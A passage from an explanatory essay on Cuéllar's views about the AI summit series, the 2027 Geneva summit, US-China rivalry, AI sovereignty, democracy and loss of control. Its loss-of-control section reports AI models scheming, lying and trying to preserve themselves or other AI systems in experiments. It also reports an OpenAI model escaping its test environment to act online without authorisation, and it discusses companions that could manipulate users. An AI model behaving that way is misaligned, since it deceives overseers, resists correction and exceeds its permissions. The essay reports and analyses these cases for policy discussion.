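Cuéllar's complaint about the commitments helps to explain how both sides could believe they were right. He thought the promises had mattered and were a good start, but that companies had often framed them from "20,000 feet". A company can technically keep a promise that general while doing very little. It could promise to test without specifying which tests it would run, how far outsiders would take part or how much of the results it would publish. It was also unclear which serious incidents it would report, and to whom.

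*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the trouble to how governments organise the summits. Its many co-authors include Bengio and two Carnegie scholars, Singer and Sheehan. The paper credits the early summits with achievements, including the Seoul commitments, but describes the series as improvised and calls for a more formal structure. It examines how to choose hosts and participants, what kind of secretariat the series needs, who sets the agenda and how often to meet. A permanent secretariat could not compel companies to act, but it could track their promises and ask about them at the next summit.

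### Did the turn to benefits weaken the agenda?

Singh asked whether the summits' shift from catastrophic risks to crop yields meant that the conversation was maturing or losing coherence. Cuéllar took a position between the two. He argued that people's view of a technology depends on what they stand to gain from it. Fossil fuels brought cheap fertiliser and transport to people who badly needed them, while someone already well off might have seen little in them beyond a business opportunity. Similarly, AI that gives decent medical advice means more to people who will never have enough human doctors nearby. He said summit participants cannot have a truly global conversation about risk if they ignore those hopes. Once they take them seriously, they can also discuss attacks on infrastructure, tension between states and the loss of human control.

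The growing number of signatories fits his argument. His 2023 essay describes delegates at Bletchley who already wanted a broader agenda, with more attention to bias, disinformation, jobs and poorer countries' access to the technology.

The argument against him is that a summit with a broad agenda has less time for the dangers that only governments and AI companies together can deal with. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* contrasted Paris with the tight focus and limited participation of the first two summits. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, welcomed the change as a chance to marginalise talk of existential risk once and for all. That is awkward for Cuéllar, who defended the broader agenda as a way to get more countries to discuss such risks.

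His argument explains why more countries would come, but not why they would then act on frontier models, which few of them build. On the evidence so far, the middle position has done more to raise attendance than to improve safety. There is also no clear link between the agenda and whether the United States, which builds the most frontier models, signs. It signed at Bletchley, when the subject was safety, refused in Paris, when the subject was largely opportunity, and signed again in Delhi, where the agenda was broader still.

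### Geneva

Cuéllar hoped the next summit would look at how AI is changing families, companies and other organisations from the inside. He admitted that this was not an obvious subject for agreements between governments, but thought it could lead to scientific cooperation. Countries could share ways to test whether models scheme against their users or might escape control, and ways to recognise when people's relationship with AI is doing them good. He mentioned a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

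At the Delhi summit, Switzerland offered to host the next one, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported. The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its two priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. These are broad enough to include the tests Cuéllar wants but do not mention them. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, CERN's director-general until 2025, in charge of preparations, though her appointment does not mean Switzerland has taken up Hassabis's idea. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will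 have no influence on the agenda.

Singh had raised the worry that a return to Europe would push developing countries' concerns aside, and Swiss ministers have tried to address it. Albert Rösti, whose department leads the preparations, said in July that Switzerland would stress participation in AI by everyone, including developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In October the country's president, Guy Parmelin, called India a key partner for the summit, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

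Preparatory events for the Geneva summit are under way. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) announced a November conference near Lausanne as part of the official programme. Its subject was AI sovereignty, a phrase Cuéllar considers overused. People consulted for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) wanted the summit to produce practical tools that would remain useful afterwards. The Swiss member of parliament Gerhard Andrey made a similar demand on 25 November in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026), writing that few summits change the course of events and that Geneva must not end with just a nice group photo.

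## His views on rivalry between states, democracy and loss of control

### Rivalry between states

Cuéllar thought governments had to make rules for AI at a time when powerful countries no longer expected trade to bring them closer together. In an April 2026 conversation with Singh, he described a vision of economic cooperation that had seemed very attractive in the 1990s. Its supporters believed the remaining obstacles were mostly technical, such as product standards and other non-tariff barriers. Experts would gradually lower these barriers until goods, money and perhaps people could move freely. He thought tensions between Russia and the United States, China and the United States, and India and China had made that vision a poor fit for the world. A government that fears its suppliers will want its own chips and models, even if it could buy them more cheaply abroad.

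Cuéllar did not conclude that the United States should simply try to beat China on AI. In an essay for *Foreign Policy*, he and Matt Sheehan suggested that whether America would stay ahead might be the wrong question. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, Chivvis and Kahl (2025) discussed the related question of what beating China would mean.

In the April interview, Cuéllar accepted that countries would compete on frontier AI, but named three agreements that they still lacked:

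- a framework that lets countries use AI for defence without a race to automate almost every part of warfare, in which people lose control of it and responsibility for it
- agreement on the three or four most useful applications of AI, with one place to coordinate money and technical help for them
- certainty that developers test, before release, every frontier model that could make it materially easier for non-state groups to design a cyber, chemical or biological attack

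A tester would compare what an attacker with little expertise could do using the model with what the same person could do using only the internet. A model that repeats what is already in textbooks would add little to the attacker's abilities. Cuéllar had worried about biological weapons for some time, but The GW Hatchet reported that in his 2024 talk he also feared that claims of misuse would lead to rules strict enough to hold back good uses.

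An agreement on testing is probably the easiest of these for rivals to accept, since terrorists threaten all of them. Limits on military AI are harder because they would restrict weapons that rivals may want to use against each other. One exception is the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*), but it does not cover most of warfare. A UN group of experts has now delivered its final report on autonomous weapons. The report could lead to a treaty, though Carnegie's Charukeshi Bhatt asks in the title of an article whether one will come too late.

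Donald Trump and Xi made little progress on any of the three agreements when Trump hosted Xi in Washington in September 2026. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Jeffrey Prescott (2026) writes that Trump's team had announced an AI dialogue and a hotline beforehand, but that the meeting produced no further details. The hotline may just mean that the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier would phone each other in a crisis. Trump said afterwards that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

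China's position may be less fixed than that suggests. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for companies to slow, or "pace", the development of new frontier models. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". But Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei had written about China. He had also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Chinese technology and policy circles were mostly sceptical of his motives and of whether a slowdown could work, but some influential people in them told the researchers they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing.

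This gives some support to Cuéllar's idea that countries can compete on AI and still agree on testing. It also suggests that China will be more willing to discuss a safety proposal that does not come with a plan to hold the country back. Such a plan might not work well anyway. Chan said in written testimony to a US House committee that distillation did not fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories, which were also making genuine innovations.

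### AI sovereignty and open-weight models

When Singh asked for the most overused phrase at the four summits, Cuéllar chose "AI sovereignty". He had heard it since Bletchley and still did not think it was clear what people meant by it. He would rather talk about benefits, trust and making sure every country gains from the technology.

He did not dismiss the concern behind the phrase. He thought it reasonable for India, which has a powerful military and nearly a fifth of the world's people, to ask what role it has at the technological frontier. It might want to make advanced hardware, or cheaper models that work in many languages. He expected Brazil, Turkey and South Korea to ask similar questions.

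He was right that the phrase is vague. It can mean owning data centres, training a national model, keeping citizens' data in the country or being able to change suppliers. A country can achieve one of these without the others. For instance, it can own a data centre but fill it with American chips and run an American model. A minister's promise of "sovereignty" therefore means little unless the minister says which of these the money will buy.

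But "benefits" and "trust" leave out who can cut off the supply, which is what defenders of the term care about most. A hospital system may benefit greatly from a foreign model and have good reason to trust its answers, yet still lose it because of another government's decision. The Trump administration's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model in the summer of 2026 were an example of this danger. Prescott writes that the administration quickly lifted them, but a foreign customer could not have counted on that. Feldstein, in *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape*, finds that other countries, like the United States, treat digital policy as a tool for bargaining over national interests. If he is right, wanting some protection against suppliers is ordinary prudence, as Cuéllar's own account of the end of the 1990s model also suggests.

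Cuéllar thought a country's dependence would be determined by the gap between open-weight models and closed ones, which a company runs on its own computers. If closed models keep a special advantage, India, for example, will have to work out terms with the American or Chinese companies that own them. If open-weight models catch up, India could use one from any country, or from an Indian company. He said in April that it was too early to tell which would happen.

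The gap matters more for some uses than others. An open-weight model a year behind may be good enough to answer farmers' questions in Marathi, but a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest models needs a better one. A country that downloads a model also still needs chips and electricity to run it. Cuéllar noted that India was making deals for data centres and energy. He suggested that India could also study, on a very large scale, how people use AI in farming and education.

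Open-weight models make the testing he hopes for harder to achieve. India can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the foreign supplier objects, but a terrorist group that downloads it can do the same. Testing before release therefore matters more for these models than for closed ones, but a country that wants independence may resent foreign testers who can delay a release.

### Democracy, courts and public deliberation

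Cuéllar was writing about AI and democracy well before the summits. In *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a Knight Institute essay written with the legal scholar Aziz Huq, he argued that regulators should look first at the policy built into an AI system, and less at whether the system violates individual rights. For example, if a school district uses a program to predict which applicants will make good teachers, the program's designers must decide whether to risk hiring more bad teachers or turning away more good ones, which is a public policy choice even if it looks like a technical setting.

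Huq and Cuéllar also saw a deeper difficulty, which is that voters are supposed to decide how to regulate AI while AI systems help to shape what voters want, for example by choosing the news they see. They also feared that if democracies failed to work out practical rules, private bodies such as Facebook's content "Supreme Court" would make the rules instead.

In *A Generative Moment*, which he wrote in June 2023 for a Microsoft anthology, Cuéllar described testing GPT-4 with questions about international law and requests for hip-hop verses that combined *Star Wars* with rules for genetic research. He hoped such models would help people claim government benefits from confusing agencies and overcome language barriers in court. According to the Carnegie Endowment's biography, he had led the California courts' work to serve millions of people with limited English.

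His main worry in the essay was how much to delegate. He wrote that the lines between advising and deciding, and between setting goals and carrying them out, are blurry. An official may formally decide each benefits claim, but if he always accepts the model's summary without opening the file, the model has in effect decided it. Cuéllar thought the limits of delegation would depend less on what the systems could do than on what people were willing to let them do. The essay discloses that Microsoft had previously given Carnegie money and that Carnegie's board chair, Penny Pritzker, was also on Microsoft's board, and it states that neither fact affected the invitation to write it.

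His most detailed work on the subject as president was *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025), written with the philosopher Seth Lazar. The paper is about AI agents, which can carry out long series of actions towards a goal. Lazar and Cuéllar were less worried about elections than many people are, because changing someone's vote is difficult and when one side finds a useful new tool, the other soon copies it. They judged that AI-generated fake content, which many had expected to bring down democracies, had so far been more or less irrelevant.

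Lazar and Cuéllar took AI companions more seriously than advertisements, which are one-way and usually have little effect. A companion can build someone's trust over months. Someone could then buy the company and quietly use that trust to change the person's political views. Lazar and Cuéllar admitted that nobody yet knows how well this would work, but they wanted to require companies that sell companions to prove that their products do not manipulate users.

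They also worried about governments staffed by AI agents. A president's orders have always passed through officials and soldiers who can object, delay or refuse, and replacing them with agents built to follow instructions would remove that check. Leaders might also use an AI arms race between states to justify restricting political and economic freedoms. This is one reason to doubt that a democracy that wins the race will necessarily come out healthier. Rachel George and Klaus (2026), in a paper for Carnegie California, likewise saw substantial threats to democracy, but thought AI could also improve representation, participation and government.

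Cuéllar was hopeful about deliberation. He told Singh that he was most excited about using AI to simulate hundreds of voices that debate and learn from one another in real time. Lazar and Cuéllar's paper describes an early system of this kind, the Habermas Machine. People in small groups write down their opinions on a question. One model drafts group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The members then rank the best drafts themselves, criticise the winner, and choose between it and a revised version. A round takes about 15 minutes.

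This could help a court or a think tank find objections it had missed, which is close to the use Cuéllar had in mind. He and Lazar insisted that it could not replace democratic decisions. People may change their minds when they have to face those who disagree with them, and the losers are more likely to accept a result if they can see how the others reached it. Cuéllar told Singh that conversations among humans would always be valuable.

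Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, are more sceptical of research on using AI to improve democracy. They say this research makes strong and often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. A machine that finds common ground is useful if citizens cannot find it themselves, but it will not help much if they already agree and powerful people ignore them.

Cuéllar's experience at the summits made him think that many arguments about AI were partly about people's place in the world, and whether their real community was their nation, city or family. He compared AI to a Rorschach test because people saw their own concerns in it. A European leader at Bletchley and ordinary visitors in Delhi had seemed to him to be asking much the same questions. His observation helps explain why technical assurances do not calm everyone. But it isn't a reason to treat fears of AI as merely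 symbolic, and Cuéllar did not use it that way.

### The comparison with corporations

In his 2024 talk, Cuéllar called job losses the most significant potential threat from AI, The GW Hatchet reported. Two years later, when Singh asked which risk people were still not taking seriously enough, he chose loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways people did not intend and cannot readily correct. He doubted that people fully understood the phrase and explained it through a comparison with corporations. His argument went roughly like this:

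1. AI is a technology, made by people, for intelligent choice and action by something other than an individual human.
2. The corporation was the "first draft" of such a technology. It is a legal person whose decisions are collective and may not be those of any one member.
3. Corporations have brought enormous economic benefits and also staggering environmental disasters. They make many of the decisions that drive the world economy, so individuals do not fully control it.
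4. Societies therefore already face the problem of aligning powerful artificial decision-makers with the interests of customers and communities as well as shareholders.
5. AI models have schemed and lied, and in controlled experiments some have tried to preserve themselves or other AI systems. A very capable system might therefore behave in ways that nobody predicted or wanted.

The comparison makes loss of control easier to imagine. A company can poison a river without being conscious or hating anyone, and even if no employee wants it to. An AI system could similarly do great harm by pursuing a goal its designers specified badly.

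Corporations differ from AI in two important ways, however. They consist of people, who can refuse an order or go to the police, and who need time to act. They are also subject to legal penalties. A court can fine a company, break it up or send its directors to prison, while a model has no money to lose and cannot be imprisoned. Courts can punish the model's developer, but that does not stop a copy running elsewhere.

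These differences make Cuéllar's warning stronger. If organisations made up of people and bound by centuries of law still cause disasters, there is less reason to be relaxed about systems with neither safeguard. He had made a similar point in *A Generative Moment*, writing that people have thousands of years of experience in constraining human action and very little with AI. The law also constrains companies less than it may seem to. Leo Strine (2025) argues that external regulation of companies that use AI is essential, and warns against letting corporations undermine it. Since companies build the most capable models, governments have to control the companies to control the AI.

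The comparison is weaker in one respect, because developers can retrain a model or switch it off far more easily than a government can reform an oil company, as long as they notice the problem and still control the system. Events in September 2026 illustrated both the ability to intervene and the risk of losing control. An OpenAI model broke out of its secure test environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet, Prescott writes, citing *Fortune*. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only with additional safeguards.

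The first four steps of the argument show that people can create something useful and fail to control it fully, but not that this will happen with AI. That claim depends on evidence about how models behave, and this evidence has become stronger since Cuéllar spoke.

### Whether to slow down

Singh also asked whether Cuéllar worried more about AI moving too fast or governments moving too slowly, and he said AI moving too fast. Yet a few minutes later he said that people should take loss of control seriously without suggesting "that we should slow down the development of these technologies".

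The two positions are compatible if governments and companies can speed up safety work enough to keep pace. Cuéllar wanted "some regulation", but "not too much of it", and mentioned two kinds of law that can adapt. Food safety rules focus on the greatest risks, and tort law lets injured people sue, so that judges can apply old principles to new products. In *A Generative Moment* he had rejected the idea that fast progress rules out standards for responsible use.

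He also thought delay could do harm. The global problem he most wanted AI to solve was unequal access to health care, and in 2024 he had told an audience that the world was short of 6.4 million doctors. Someone who will never have a doctor nearby may lose a great deal if a good medical model arrives five years late. He also worried about economic competition, telling the same audience, "You can't be on the cutting edge and also constrain it." That view is much blunter than the one in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024), which warned that the AI community could split between laissez-faire and calls for overregulation.

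Cuéllar did not seem sure safety work could keep up. He told Singh that even for governments that used these flexible methods, "the technology is still moving awfully fast". Tort law is especially limited here because it mostly works after someone has suffered harm. That is tolerable for a faulty appliance, but a lawsuit cannot undo an epidemic or bring an escaped model back under control.

Those who want to slow down say the gap between AI and its safeguards is growing. Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that researchers increasingly use AI models to build better models, while safety measures keep failing. Leicht says most developers would rather catch up on safety before they accelerate again. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement calling for the tools to pace development deliberately. Less than six weeks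 after Anthropic hired Cuéllar, Amodei, the company's head, published an essay asking for something Cuéllar had declined to suggest in April.

Slowing down need not mean giving up the medical benefits, because hospitals could keep using existing models while companies delayed more powerful ones. The advocates' diagnosis seems better than Cuéllar's here, but they do not yet have a workable plan. Leicht says companies would first have to agree on what "paced" development means. They could measure it by what models can do or by the computing power used to build new ones. Outside evaluators might then need access to unreleased models, internal records and staff communications. The government would have to permit the coordination and stop any company from breaking the agreement, and Trump has shown no interest in doing so.

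Cuéllar's preferred course faces much the same difficulty. To be certain that every dangerous frontier model is tested, rival countries too need tools to check independently what companies are doing. Singer thinks these tools are essential, but says the science behind them is at an early stage and nobody yet knows what is technically possible.
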